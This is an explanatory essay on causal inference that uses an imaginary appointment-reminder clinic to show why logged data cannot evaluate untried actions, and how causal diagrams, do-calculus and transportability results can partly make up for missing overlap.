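# Transportability and causal structure as substitutes for data overlap

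## Why can logged data not say what an untried action would do?

Causal inference is the branch of statistics that studies the effects of actions, such as what would happen to a patient, a pupil or a market if somebody did one thing rather than another. It usually relies on records of what people have already done, such as those kept by hospitals, websites and governments. Statisticians have developed many methods for using these records to evaluate a new way of acting before anyone adopts it. These methods require a condition called overlap, or positivity, which means that whoever produced the record must have had some chance of taking each action under evaluation in every situation that matters. An untried action, one that appears nowhere in the record, fails this condition.

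Another line of work tries to do without overlap by using knowledge of how causes produce their effects. Its tools are causal diagrams, models of mechanisms, and theorems about transportability, which concern when a result from one setting holds in another.

### Judging one policy from another's records

Each record in logged data contains a situation $x$, the action $a$ taken in it, and the outcome $y$ that followed. A policy is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. Off-policy evaluation uses data gathered under one policy to estimate how well another would do. *Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (Taufiq, 2024) gives the example of a doctor who wants to assess a new treatment from records of a standard one, because a randomised trial would be slow, costly or unethical. Importance weighting, the basic method of the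 field, cannot evaluate the new treatment if every patient in the records had the standard one, as the example taken literally implies.

Take an imaginary clinic that reminds patients of their appointments. It sends a letter to 80% of them and phones the other 20%, and it picks at random who gets which. Out of 1,000 patients, 800 received letters and 480 of those attended (60%); 200 received calls and 150 of those attended (75%). The manager now wonders what would happen if the clinic sent half of its patients a letter and phoned the other half. Nobody has to try it. Importance weighting answers the question by counting each old record more or less heavily, according to how much more or less often the new policy would have taken the same action:

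$$\hat V(\pi)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i\mid x_i)}{\pi_0(a_i\mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the old policy, $\pi$ is the new one, and $y_i$ is 1 if patient $i$ attended and 0 if not. Each letter has weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 and each call has weight 0.5/0.2 = 2.5. The estimate is (480 × 0.625 + 150 × 2.5)/1,000 = 67.5%, which is halfway between 60% and 75% because the new policy uses letters and calls equally often.

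The random choice matters because another way of choosing could have biased the log. If the receptionists had called only patients who missed their last appointment, and had not recorded this, calls would look less effective in the log than they are. Taufiq calls the needed assumption "no unmeasured confounding", which means that whoever chose the actions did not use any information that is relevant to the outcome but missing from the records. The clinic meets this assumption because its receptionists chose at random, but its log still can't show what an untried action would do.

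Suppose an AI system, asked to raise attendance, proposes that staff visit every patient at home a few days before the appointment. The clinic has never made home visits, so the old probability of a visit is zero and the ratio in the formula is 1/0. The division by zero never occurs in the calculation, because the sum runs over records and no record contains a visit. The new policy would never send a letter or make a call, so every record gets weight zero and the estimated attendance is 0%. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) proves the general rule that the estimator's bias equals minus the expected reward that the new policy would collect from actions the old policy never took. Home visits are the new policy's only action, so the estimate misses the policy's entire value.

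The estimate of zero can also be optimistic, depending on how outcomes are coded. If the clinic codes a missed appointment as −1 and a kept one as 0, the records carry the same information, but an estimate of 0 now means perfect attendance. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example on this scale, with a good policy truly worth −0.1 and a bad one worth −0.7. If the bad policy makes 60% of its choices among actions missing from the log, the estimator can leave out as much as 0.6 of its losses, and the two policies then look equally good. A learning algorithm that picks the best-scoring policy may therefore return the bad one even with infinite data. A common variant of the estimator divides by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. It gives 0/0 for visits alone, and 75% for a policy of half visits and half calls, as though visits worked as well as calls.

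### Two worlds with the same records

No estimator can learn the effect of a home visit from the clinic's logged data alone if the clinic has never tried one. In two worlds that differ only in what a home visit would do, the clinic could have done the same things with the same results.

| | Attendance after a letter | Attendance after a call | Attendance after a visit (never logged) |
|---|---|---|---|
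| First world | 60% | 75% | 90% |
| Second world | 60% | 75% | 10% |

Both worlds are believable. In the first, the visitor reminds the patient of the date and arranges a lift. In the second, patients ask the visitor their questions on the doorstep and then see no reason to come in. Because the clinic never made a visit, both worlds produce the same records with the same probabilities, including every subgroup and correlation an analyst could compute. An estimator is a function of the records, so it gives the same answer in both. The true figures are 80 percentage points apart, so any single answer is wrong by at least 40 points in one world or the other. A million more letters and calls would make the estimates of 60% and 75% more precise but would not help an analyst choose between 90% and 10%.

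*Generative Policy Improvement from Observational Data* (Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) uses this argument in a proof, with two processes that match on everything the old policy could have produced but differ on one action it never took. The argument rests on a distinction that the economist James Heckman has long insisted on. *Econometric Causality* (Heckman, 2008) separates three tasks: defining the hypothetical outcomes, asking whether unlimited data would reveal them, and estimating them from a finite sample. More records of the same kind help only with estimation, and even an unlimited number would not reveal what the home visit would do.

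Analysts can still produce a number by fitting a model that predicts attendance from features of the reminder. If they score personal contact as 0 for a letter, 1 for a call and 2 for a visit, a straight line through 60% and 75% predicts 90% for visits. The line fits the log perfectly in both worlds, but the prediction depends on scoring a visit as 2 and drawing a straight line, and neither choice came from the data. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2024), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, call the assumption behind such extrapolation "strong and unverifiable", and prefer to bound the answer by assuming only that outcomes vary smoothly across similar cases.

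Another response is to choose policies cautiously. *Policy learning "without" overlap* (Jin, Ren and colleagues, 2022) subtracts a margin for error from each policy's estimated value and chooses the policy with the highest remainder. The log then has to cover only the actions of the best policy, not every action that a policy might take. If visits are the clinic's best option, the method's guarantee no longer holds, because the log doesn't cover them. A cautious manager who keeps to phone calls gives up 15 points of attendance in the first world and avoids a loss of 65 in the second. That may well be the right decision, but it doesn't predict what visits would do.

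### The vocabulary of causal structure

Short of making a visit, only knowledge of how reminders work could separate the two worlds. A structural causal model is a way of writing such knowledge down. It has one equation per variable, and each equation states how that variable arises from its causes and from chance. For the clinic, let $A$ be the reminder, $M$ whether the patient remembers the appointment on the day, and $Y$ whether the patient attends:

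$$A=f_A(U_A),\qquad M=f_M(A,U_M),\qquad Y=f_Y(M,U_Y)$$

The $U$ terms stand for chance and for everything the model leaves out. Each equation describes a mechanism, the process that produces one variable from its direct causes. The model's causal diagram has an arrow from each direct cause to its effect, here $A \to M \to Y$. Remembering is a mediator, a variable through which the action affects the outcome. There is no arrow straight from $A$ to $Y$ because we assume that a reminder changes attendance only by changing who remembers.

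An equation of this sort expresses more than a correlation. In *Econometric Causality*, Heckman and Pinto (2023) name two properties that distinguish it. The first is stability, which the economist Ragnar Frisch called autonomy and which means that the equation stays the same when someone changes its inputs. The second is direction. An analyst can often invert an equation to predict the cause from the effect, but the inverted equation is generally not causal. For example, a clinic can use attendance to guess which patients remembered their appointments, but bringing a patient who forgot in by taxi does not change whether that patient remembered.

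An intervention, written do($x$), sets a variable to a value from outside, overriding its own equation. Under do($A$ = call), the clinic phones everybody, and the equations for remembering and attending stay the same. Attendance can then differ from attendance among the patients who happened to get a call. When receptionists phone the unreliable patients, attendance among phoned patients mixes the effect of the call with the habits of the people called, while attendance under do($A$ = call) reflects the call alone. If the clinic chose whom to phone at random, the two figures would match. The do notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Heckman and Pinto call the same operation fixing and credit it to the economist Trygve Haavelmo's 1943 work.

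A quantity is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions together leave it only one possible value. Two models prove that a quantity is not identifiable if they satisfy the assumptions and generate the same data but give it different values. The two worlds prove this for attendance under do($A$ = visit). Identifying the effect of visits without making any visits therefore requires an added assumption that excludes one of the worlds.

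The diagram $A \to M \to Y$ shows how such an assumption can help. Nobody has seen what $f_M$ produces when the input is a visit, so the share of visited patients who would remember remains unknown. But the equation for attendance does not contain the reminder. If the clinic has recorded who remembered, and nothing outside the model drives both remembering and attending, then the data on letters and calls already show how remembering affects attendance. Only the effect of a visit on remembering is still missing. The log cannot justify leaving out an arrow from $A$ to $Y$, so someone has to defend that choice on other grounds. The diagram is false in the second world, because the doorstep conversation there keeps patients away by a route that has nothing to do with memory.

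### Three kinds of novelty

How much structure a prediction needs depends on what is new about the action. Three cases come up again and again:

1. A known action in a new setting. The clinic's phone calls might move to a town where few people answer an unknown number.
2. A new amount or combination of known actions, such as three calls instead of one, or a letter followed by a call.
3. An action that works through a mechanism not in the model, such as a home visit that ends with the offer of a lift.

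The clinic has already logged calls, so to predict their effect in the new town, the forecaster needs to know which mechanisms differ between the two places. To predict the effect of three calls, the forecaster needs to know how a familiar mechanism behaves beyond one call per patient, which is all the clinic has logged. The model has no equation for the effect of offering a lift because it leaves out transport, and studying memory would not supply one.

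Heckman drew up a similar list for economic policy: evaluating interventions that governments have carried out, forecasting their effects in other environments, and forecasting the effects of interventions that nobody has ever experienced. He describes the last as a fundamental problem in knowledge that policy analysts have to solve daily. It includes both the three calls and the offer of a lift, which are worth separating because knowing the form of a familiar equation does not help one notice that another is missing. Heckman (2023), in lecture slides also titled *Econometric Causality*, adds that the rival tradition of programme evaluation can handle new policies only by trying them in demonstration programmes.

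Whether an action counts as new depends on the model. A forecaster might reasonably treat the home visit as a stronger phone call if the visitor only gives a reminder, but if the visitor also offers transport or causes offence, the visit works through mechanisms that the model lacks. A forecaster therefore needs to know something about how the visit works before classifying it, and the log does not contain that information.

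### When the action is a text or a plan

Missing visits are easy to spot when there are only two kinds of reminder, but gaps in the data are harder to spot when a language model generates the action. For this case, Schweisthal and colleagues state the usual overlap condition that, in almost every context $x$, the old system must give positive probability to any action $a$ that the new policy might choose. But $a$ is now an entire message or headline, and they note that the old system concentrates on a vanishingly small fraction of the possible ones. A model that samples each word from its full vocabulary gives every text some positive probability, so overlap can hold formally even when a billion records contain nothing like a text the new policy might choose.

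One remedy is to use only texts that the old system could have written. The method sorts logged texts into a few broad strategies, learns which strategy suits which context, and then draws texts from the old system until one matches the chosen strategy. On a benchmark of personalised film descriptions with simulated user responses, this raised the average score from 0.103 to 0.236. Choosing better among the outputs a system already produces can evidently improve results a lot.

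Thin overlap makes estimates unreliable well before the probability reaches zero. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) compared five language-model configurations on 4,961 prompts. Importance weighting put pairs of them in the right order 47% of the time, about as often as chance, even with stabilised weights that passed the usual check for a few dominant records. The cause was poor coverage. For configurations that differed meaningfully from the old one, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in the region where the new configuration's typical responses lie. The paper derives a lower bound on the standard error that is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\beta n}$, where $\beta$ is the share of the $n$ logged responses that fall in that region. If $\beta$ drops to a quarter of its value, the analyst needs four times as much data to keep the same bound, and if $\beta$ is zero,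 no amount is enough. The best approach, which ordered 94% of pairs correctly, generated new responses and scored them with a calibrated automatic judge. This amounts to trying the action, which is practical here because the responses can be generated without being sent to anyone.

Plans are harder to evaluate because they have several steps, and the ratios for each step multiply. If a new agent is twice as likely as the old one to make each of 20 logged moves, the weight on that one record is $2^{20}$, a little over a million. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, reject weighting for language-model agents for this reason, and note that live trials cost money and can have irreversible side effects. They train a simulator of the environment on the logged episodes and let the new agent act inside it. One component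 of the simulator is designed to keep its output close to what the log contains, so for a plan unlike anything logged, the simulator has to extrapolate, much as the straight line did for home visits.

An overseer, the person or group who must judge what an AI system proposes or has done, may come to trust the system because its past proposals turned out well. That record supports further proposals of the same sort, but an AI that can invent strategies will also propose things outside the record. For example, a long run of successful letters and calls is compatible with either 10% or 90% attendance after a visit. The overseer can run a small trial of a new strategy if that is safe, but if a trial could do irreversible harm, the overseer has to predict the outcome from some account of how the strategy works.

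## How does transportability carry a result from one setting to another?

Researchers usually run a trial in one place and want to use the result in another. The older literature on this step, known as external validity, mostly lists what can go wrong. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, instead ask which assumptions would justify the step. In their terms, the trial takes place in a source setting, and the forecaster wants the effect of the same action in a target setting, where researchers can observe but not experiment. The effect is transportable if it is identifiable from the source data and the target observations together.

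### Marking what may differ

Take a clinic that phones a random half of its patients before their appointments and gives the rest no reminder. A clinic in another town, where the patients are older, wants to know what calls would do there. It has records but no trial. An analyst can set out the problem in three steps:

1. Draw one causal diagram for both towns. Let $X$ be the call, $Z$ the patient's age group and $Y$ attendance. The arrows are $X \to Y$, $Z \to Y$ and $Z \to X$, the last because receptionists ordinarily phone older patients more often.
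2. For each variable, ask whether its mechanism might differ between the towns. It differs if the equation differs, or if the chance influences in the equation have a different distribution.
3. Wherever the answer is yes, add a marker $S$ with an arrow into that variable. Here the only marker is $S \to Z$, because the towns differ in age.

The result is a selection diagram, in which the markers the analyst leaves out matter most. Adding a marker only allows for a possible difference, but omitting one asserts that the whole mechanism is the same in both places, including influences that nobody recorded. For example, an analyst who puts no marker on $Y$ is claiming that patients of a given age respond to a call in the same way in both towns. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that drawing a selection diagram takes more knowledge than drawing an ordinary causal diagram, and critics doubt that anyone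 can have that knowledge without already knowing the target very well.

An analyst who knows nothing about how the towns compare has to mark every variable. The trial then contributes nothing, and the effect has to be estimated from the target's own records, if it can be estimated at all. A marker on $X$ alone does not stop the trial's result from carrying over. It means that the towns differ in whom they ordinarily phone, and random assignment removed that influence from the trial.

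### The three rules of do-calculus

An asterisk marks a quantity in the target, so $P^*(y\mid do(x))$ is the probability of attendance there if the clinic phoned everybody. The marker works like a switch between the two towns, with $s^*$ as its target position:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x)) = P(y\mid do(x), s^*)$$

The analyst now has to rewrite the right-hand side using only measurable quantities. Pearl's do-calculus has three rules for this, each with a condition that the analyst checks on the diagram.

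The conditions concern paths, which are chains of arrows pointing in any direction. Conditioning on a variable in the middle of a path blocks the path, unless two arrows meet head to head at that variable. In that case the path is already blocked, and conditioning on the variable, or on one of its effects, opens it. Suppose patients miss appointments because they forget or because the car breaks down, and the two causes are unrelated. If a patient missed an appointment and the car was fine, she probably forgot, so conditioning on the absence makes the two causes informative about each other. When a set of variables $W$ blocks every path between $Y$ and $Z$, $Y$ and $Z$ are independent given $W$, written $Y \perp Z \mid W$.

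In the rules below, $G_{\overline{X}}$ is the diagram without the arrows into $X$, and $G_{\underline{X}}$ is the diagram without the arrows out of it.

1. Drop or add an observation. If $Z$ carries no further information about $Y$ once somebody has set $X$ and observed $W$, the analyst can ignore it:
$$P(y\mid do(x),z,w)=P(y\mid do(x),w)\quad\text{if } (Y\perp Z\mid X,W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}}$$
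2. Exchange an action for an observation. If the only open paths between $Z$ and $Y$ are those that start with an arrow out of $Z$, then setting $Z$ and seeing it give the same answer:
$$P(y\mid do(x),do(z),w)=P(y\mid do(x),z,w)\quad\text{if } (Y\perp Z\mid X,W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\underline{Z}}$$
3. Drop or add an action. If setting $Z$ has no route by which to change $Y$, the analyst can ignore the action:
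$$P(y\mid do(x),do(z),w)=P(y\mid do(x),w)\quad\text{if } (Y\perp Z\mid X,W) \text{ in } G_{\overline{X}\,\overline{Z(W)}}$$

In the last condition, $Z(W)$ is the set of variables in $Z$ that are not direct or indirect causes of any variable in $W$ after the arrows into $X$ are removed.

Under Pearl and Bareinboim's criterion, an effect is transportable if the rules of do-calculus can turn $P(y\mid do(x),s)$ into an expression in which $S$ appears only as a condition in terms without a do-operator. Observational data from the target can supply those terms because they involve no intervention. The terms with a do-operator don't contain $S$, so the source experiments can supply them. A term with both would require an experiment in the target, which nobody can run.

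### The transport formula, with numbers

For the two towns the derivation takes three lines. It begins by splitting the outcome by age:

$$\begin{aligned}
P^*(y\mid do(x)) &= \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z,s^*)\,P(z\mid do(x),s^*)\\
&= \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P(z\mid do(x),s^*)\\
&= \sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\,P^*(z)
\end{aligned}$$

The second line uses rule 1, because the only path from $S$ to $Y$ runs through age and conditioning on age blocks it. The third line uses rule 3, because phoning people does not change their age. The result is a transport formula, which takes the effect within each age group from the trial and the mix of ages from the target's records.

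Suppose the trial found the following.

| | Attendance without a call | Attendance with a call | Effect | Share of patients, source | Share of patients, target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 70% | 30% |
| Old | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 30% | 70% |

The average effect in the source is 0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.30 = 0.16. In the target it is 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.7 × 0.30 = 0.24. A manager who applied the trial's average to the target would understate the benefit by a third. The formula requires a trial result for every age group in the target, so it cannot estimate the effect in an age group that the trial left out.

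Demographers have reweighted averages in this way for more than a century. The diagram adds a test of when reweighting is right, which Pearl and Bareinboim show the data alone cannot provide. In their example, age was never recorded, and the researchers have only language skill as a stand-in. A clinic might have email addresses instead. Suppose that in the first town all the young patients and none of the old ones gave an address, and that in the second town only 30% of patients did. If the second town has the same mix of ages and its receptionists just ask less often, the true effect there is still 0.16, and reweighting by email address would wrongly give 0.24. If the second town really is older, 0.16 is wrong. The records on calls, addresses and attendance can look identical in the two cases, so an analyst has to know why fewer patients gave an address to decide whether the marker belongs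 on age or on the giving of addresses.

### When the marker sits on a mediator

Now suppose that the towns have the same ages but people in the second town are less willing to answer an unknown number. Let $M$ be whether the patient answers, with arrows $X \to M \to Y$ and a marker on $M$. Reweighting by $P^*(m)$, the share of all patients who answer a call, would be a mistake, because that share depends on how many people the clinic phones. The rules give a different formula:

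$$\begin{aligned}
P^*(y\mid do(x)) &= \sum_m P^*(y\mid do(x),m)\,P^*(m\mid do(x))\\
&= \sum_m P(y\mid do(x),m)\,P^*(m\mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

Rule 1 lets the analyst take the first factor from the trial, because answering blocks the path from $S$ to attendance. Rule 2 turns $do(x)$ into plain $x$ in the second factor, because nothing hidden affects both who gets a call and who answers.

Suppose that 80% of the people called in the trial answered. Those who answered attended 80% of the time, and everyone else attended 55% of the time, whether or not the clinic had phoned them. Calls then raised attendance from 55% to 0.8 × 0.80 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 75%. If only 40% answer in the second town, calls there would raise attendance to 0.4 × 0.80 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 65%, so the effect would fall from 20 percentage points to 10.

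This calculation has two requirements. First, the target must already have phoned some patients, for whatever reason, and recorded who answered, because otherwise nobody can estimate $P^*(m\mid x)$. Second, no hidden trait may affect both answering and attending. If conscientious people are more likely to do both, then the marker and conscientiousness both have arrows into $M$. Conditioning on $M$ then opens a path from the marker to attendance, and rule 1 no longer applies.

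In larger diagrams the formulas get longer, but they still divide the work between the two settings. One of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples has two marked mechanisms, two variables $W$ and $Z$ between the action and the outcome, and a background variable $T$:

$$P^*(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid do(x),z)\sum_w P^*(z\mid w)\sum_t P(w\mid do(x),t)\,P^*(t)$$

The trial provides the response of $W$ within each background group and the response of $Y$ at each level of $Z$. Observational data from the target provide the size of each group and the link from $W$ to $Z$. Researchers don't need to measure two other variables in the diagram, because the formula doesn't include them. They can learn all this before collecting any data and plan the studies around it.

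### A case where transport fails

The smallest diagram in which transport is impossible has an action $X$, an outcome $Y$, a hidden cause of both, and a marker on $Y$. In *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results*, Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) prove that no transport formula exists for this diagram, again by building two models with the same data and different answers.

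The models are abstract, but an example with two drugs fits them. Half the patients have a hidden trait that makes them prefer drug 1, and the other half prefer drug 0. Outside a trial, all patients take the drug they prefer. In the source setting, the preferred drug does nothing and the other one cures, so nobody recovers in ordinary practice, but half the patients recover in a trial of either drug. In the target setting, everyone takes the preferred drug and recovers.

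If doctors gave everybody in the target drug 1, half the patients would be taking the drug they prefer, and they would recover. The other half would be taking a drug that such patients never take in the target. In one model these patients do not recover, because the pattern from the source has reversed, so the recovery rate under $do(X=1)$ is 1/2. In the other model the rate is 1, because everyone in the target recovers whichever drug they take.

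The target has the same overlap problem as the home visits, because its records lack one combination of patient and drug. The source trial covered that combination, but the marker on $Y$ means that the analyst cannot assume the source's result holds in the target. Removing the marker would make the effect transportable without any new data. Bareinboim and Pearl show that a marker on an earlier variable also prevents transport if that variable lies on the path to the outcome and shares a hidden cause with the action.

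### What completeness promises

When an analyst fails to find a derivation, one may still exist. Bareinboim and Pearl's sID algorithm determines whether it does. The algorithm breaks the effect into factors, one for each cluster of variables connected by hidden causes. It then checks whether each factor can be taken unchanged from the source experiments or computed from the target's observations alone. If neither is possible for some factor, the algorithm stops and returns the part of the diagram responsible, called an s-hedge. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains no s-hedge for it, and that the three rules, together with ordinary probability, are enough to derive every transport formula.

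The algorithm is therefore complete, which means that when it fails, every other method must also fail, given the same diagram and the same kinds of data. Completeness does not guarantee that the diagram is right, and a wrong diagram can produce a formula that gives the wrong number. The theorem also assumes unlimited data without measurement error and allows the equations to take any form. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that an analyst who assumes more, for instance that two influences simply add together, may be able to transport effects for which the algorithm fails.

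For untried actions, the most important assumption is the one about the source. The theorem assumes that researchers have already run every possible experiment there on the variables in the diagram, including the action in question, but real sources have data from fewer experiments.

### Combining several experiments

Later work relaxed that assumption, by allowing only some experiments in the source and by drawing on several sources at once. Pearl and Bareinboim report that several sources together can sometimes fix an effect that none of them fixes alone. Park and Lee (2025), in *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits*, work through a case with variables $A$, $B$, $C$ and $Y$, where the forecaster wants the effect of setting $A$ on $Y$ in the target. One source has only observations, and hidden influences on $B$ and $Y$ keep it from yielding the effect. The other source has an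 experiment that set both $A$ and $C$, but $C$ arises differently there than in the target. The combined formula is:

$$P^*(y\mid do(a))=\sum_{b,c}P^1(c\mid a,b)\,P^2(b,y\mid do(a,c))$$

The observational source shows how $C$ normally responds, and the experiment shows how $B$ and $Y$ behave when the experimenter sets $A$ and $C$. With several sources, the general test is whether each factor of the effect can be computed from at least one source whose relevant mechanisms carry no marker.

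Experiments can also fall short by measuring the wrong thing. Tikka and Karvanen (2018), in *Surrogate Outcomes and Transportability*, consider experiments that recorded something other than the outcome of interest. In their simplest case an experiment measured only a mediator $Z$, and separate observational records contain the action, the mediator and the outcome. If $Z$ blocks every path between the action and the outcome other than those that start with an arrow out of the action, then:

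$$P(y\mid do(x))=\sum_z P(y\mid x,z)\,P(z\mid do(x))$$

For example, suppose a trial comparing letters with calls asked patients on the day of their appointment whether they remembered it, but didn't record who came. The trial found that 60% remembered after a letter and 90% after a call. Other records show that 80% of patients who remember attend, and that 30% of those who forget come anyway, perhaps because a relative reminds them. Attendance would then be 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 60% after a letter and 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 75% after a call. These are the rates the imaginary clinic logged, but we calculated them without a trial that measured attendance.

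Tikka and Karvanen solve harder cases by treating each experiment as if it came from a separate setting, with markers on every variable that the experiment neither set nor measured. This lets them run an existing transportability algorithm. Any formula it finds is valid for the original problem. They do not prove that the algorithm finds a formula whenever one exists, so its failure is less conclusive than a failure of sID.

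A related method uses surrogate experiments to study the effect of a variable that nobody can set directly. These experiments set a different variable instead. For example, a clinic that cannot make patients remember can randomise reminders, and on some causal diagrams this is enough to identify the effect of remembering.

### When the diagram leaves a range

If no formula exists, the data and the diagram may still rule out most answers. *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization* (Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim, 2025) shows how to find the worst value of a target quantity that the data and the diagram allow. The paper applies this method to the error rate of a classifier, a program that predicts a label, in a new setting from which its users have no data.

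The method starts by listing every possible mechanism. If a cause and its effect are both yes-or-no variables, the effect can respond in only four ways: always yes, always no, the same as the cause, or the opposite of the cause. Any model, however complicated, is equivalent to a mixture of these four types. The analyst requires each source's mixtures to reproduce that source's data and unmarked mechanisms to have the same mixture in every setting, then searches the remaining possibilities for the one with the highest error. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that the resulting bound is tight, so only new data or assumptions could improve it. For larger problems, they replace the list of types with neural networks.

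In one of their simulated examples, two classifiers did about equally well in the sources, and only the diagram distinguished the one that could fail badly in a target. The first classifier used one unstable feature. Its error was 1% and 4% in the two sources but 49% in a target chosen as an illustration, and the search found a compatible target where it was about 90%. The second classifier predicted from a variable whose mechanism carried no marker. Its error was 3% and 5% in the sources and about 5% in the worst case.

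The bound concerns prediction under the target's ordinary conditions, so it does not by itself give the effect of an action. Park and Lee compute ranges for the effects of actions and use them to shorten experiments in the target. They study the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks an action and sees the reward. The learner tries to minimize regret, which is the reward lost compared with always picking the best action.

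The best action in a source setting can be the wrong choice in the target. In Park and Lee's opening example, 40% of people in Houston and 70% in Boston have a hidden trait. If a drug works only in people without the trait, and withholding the drug works only in people with the trait, then in Houston giving the drug succeeds 60% of the time and withholding it 40%. In Boston, the rates are 30% and 70%. A learner in Boston that trusted the Houston data would start by giving the drug, which is the worse choice there.

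Their algorithm uses the source data to put a floor and a ceiling on the reward of each action in the target. In one simulation, four of the available actions set two yes-or-no variables, $A$ and $B$. The source experiment had set only $B$ and let $A$ take its own course. The two settings differed in how $A$ arises but not in how the reward does, so the source implies the following range in the target:

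$$P_b(a,y{=}1)\;\le\; E[Y\mid do(a,b)]\;\le\; P_b(a,y{=}1)+1-P_b(a)$$

Here $P_b$ is the distribution in the source when somebody sets $B$ to $b$. For people whose $A$ happened to equal $a$, the experiment shows the outcome of the combination. It gives no information about how the others would respond to that combination, so the lower bound comes from assuming that all of them would fail and the upper bound from assuming that all would succeed. For $A=1$ and $B=0$ the range was 0.8325 to 1. Two of the other combinations had upper bounds below 0.80, so the algorithm dropped them without trying them.

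Over 50,000 rounds, the average regret was 47.94, about 37% of the 130.16 for a similar algorithm that used the diagram but no source data. In two further simulations, the figures were 38.6% and 55.1% of the baseline. In the 38.6% case, the ranges excluded no action, and the whole gain came from keeping the learner's optimistic estimate for each action within the transported limits. Park and Lee supplied the correct diagram and markers in every simulation, so the results show how much correct structure helps, but not how a mistaken marker would affect regret.

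### What is left for an action that nobody has tried

The width of the range above is $1-P_b(a)$, the share of people in the source who did not have $A=a$. If nobody had it, the range runs from 0 to 1 and the data rule out nothing. The exact formulas also need data on the action. In the age formula, $P(y\mid do(x),z)$ comes from a trial of $x$. In the mediator formula, the trial must have tested $x$ and the target must also have records of $x$. Transportability therefore helps with a known action in a new setting. It can't give the effect of a home visit if no clinic has ever made one, because there is no source to transport the effect from.

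An analyst can still transport the parts of the effect that do not involve the action. If a visit works only through memory, the attendance rates measured with letters and calls also apply to visited patients who remember (80%) and who forget (30%). Let $p$ be the share of visited patients who would remember. Attendance after a visit is then $0.3+0.5p$, which lies between 30% and 80% whatever $p$ is. A small pilot could estimate $p$ by asking visited patients only whether they remembered.

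This calculation depends mostly on the assumption that visits work only through memory. The assumption fails in both of the worlds that fit the clinic's log equally well, and their attendance rates of 90% and 10% fall outside the range. A pilot with questions only about memory would have missed both worlds.

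## Which missing data can a causal diagram make up for?

A forecaster who knows the causal diagram may be able to combine the log with a fact from outside it to predict the result of a home visit that nobody has made.

Another imaginary clinic books appointments on its patients' behalf, so many of them don't know they have one. It randomly chooses whether to send each patient a letter or phone them, and it records whether the patient learned of the appointment.

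| | Share who learn of the appointment | Attendance if they learn of it | Attendance if they don't | Overall attendance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | 50% | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| Call | 80% | 60% | 30% | 54% |

Suppose that a home visit affects attendance only through whether the patient learns of the appointment, and that nothing hidden affects both learning of it and attending. If a visit would inform 95% of patients, the predicted attendance is

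$$0.95\times 0.60+0.05\times 0.30=0.585$$

or 58.5%. The numbers in this sum have different origins:

- The 60% and the 30% come from the log. They apply to visited patients only if knowing about an appointment has the same effect however the patient came to know, and only if informed and uninformed patients don't differ in some hidden way that matters for attendance.
- The 95% comes from outside the log, which contains no visits. The clinic might get it from a small pilot, from a delivery firm's figures on how many people are at home, or from a guess. The 5% is the remainder.

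The prediction does not depend very heavily on the outside number. If visits informed only 70% of patients, predicted attendance would be 51%. A wrong diagram could cause a larger error, as with the earlier forecast about remembering.

### Two errors that leave the log unchanged

Now suppose that visits also offend some patients, which cuts attendance by 20 percentage points. The diagram shows this effect as an arrow directly from the reminder to attendance. True attendance after a visit is then 38.5%, lower than after a letter. The clinic expected attendance to be 4.5 points higher after a visit than after a call, but it is 15.5 points lower.

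An analyst can look for such an arrow by comparing patients who learned of the appointment from a letter with those who learned of it from a call. Here 60% of each group attend, and 30% of uninformed patients attend after either kind of reminder. The comparison provides no evidence that a call affects attendance by any route that a letter does not. It cannot show whether visits offend patients, because it includes no visited patients.

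A hidden cause can also make the forecast wrong without changing the log. Suppose that a call would inform everyone a letter would, and that a visit would inform all of those people and some others. The 20% of patients whom neither letters nor calls inform may avoid anything to do with hospitals, and would attend at 30% even if they knew about the appointment. A visit would then inform another 15 patients in every hundred without changing what any of them does. Attendance would be 0.80 × 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 54%, the same as with a call. The log is as consistent with this explanation as with the original one, because it has no record of how the hard-to-reach patients behave once they are informed.

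### Overlap moves to the inputs of each mechanism

Written in general form, with $a$ for the new action and $m$ for the state of the mediator, the calculation is

$$P(y\mid do(a))=\sum_m P(y\mid m)\,P(m\mid do(a))$$

Ordinary off-policy evaluation requires a log in which the action $a$ had some chance of occurring. This formula instead requires that every state $m$ the action can produce had some chance of occurring in the log, and that we know separately how often the action would produce each state. The diagram therefore lets us replace overlap in actions with overlap in the inputs of each mechanism, plus knowledge of how the new action sets those inputs.

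This exchange is often a good one, because an action can be new in many ways while the mediator has few states. A clinic could think of hundreds of reminders, and each would leave a patient either informed or not. But "informed" may be too coarse a description, and a finer one makes the diagram more credible but overlap harder to find. For example, a visitor might explain what the examination involves, which neither a letter nor a call does. The analyst could add a second mediator for whether the patient knows what to expect. It would then be easier to believe that visits affect attendance only through the mediators, but the log may contain no patients who knew what to expect.

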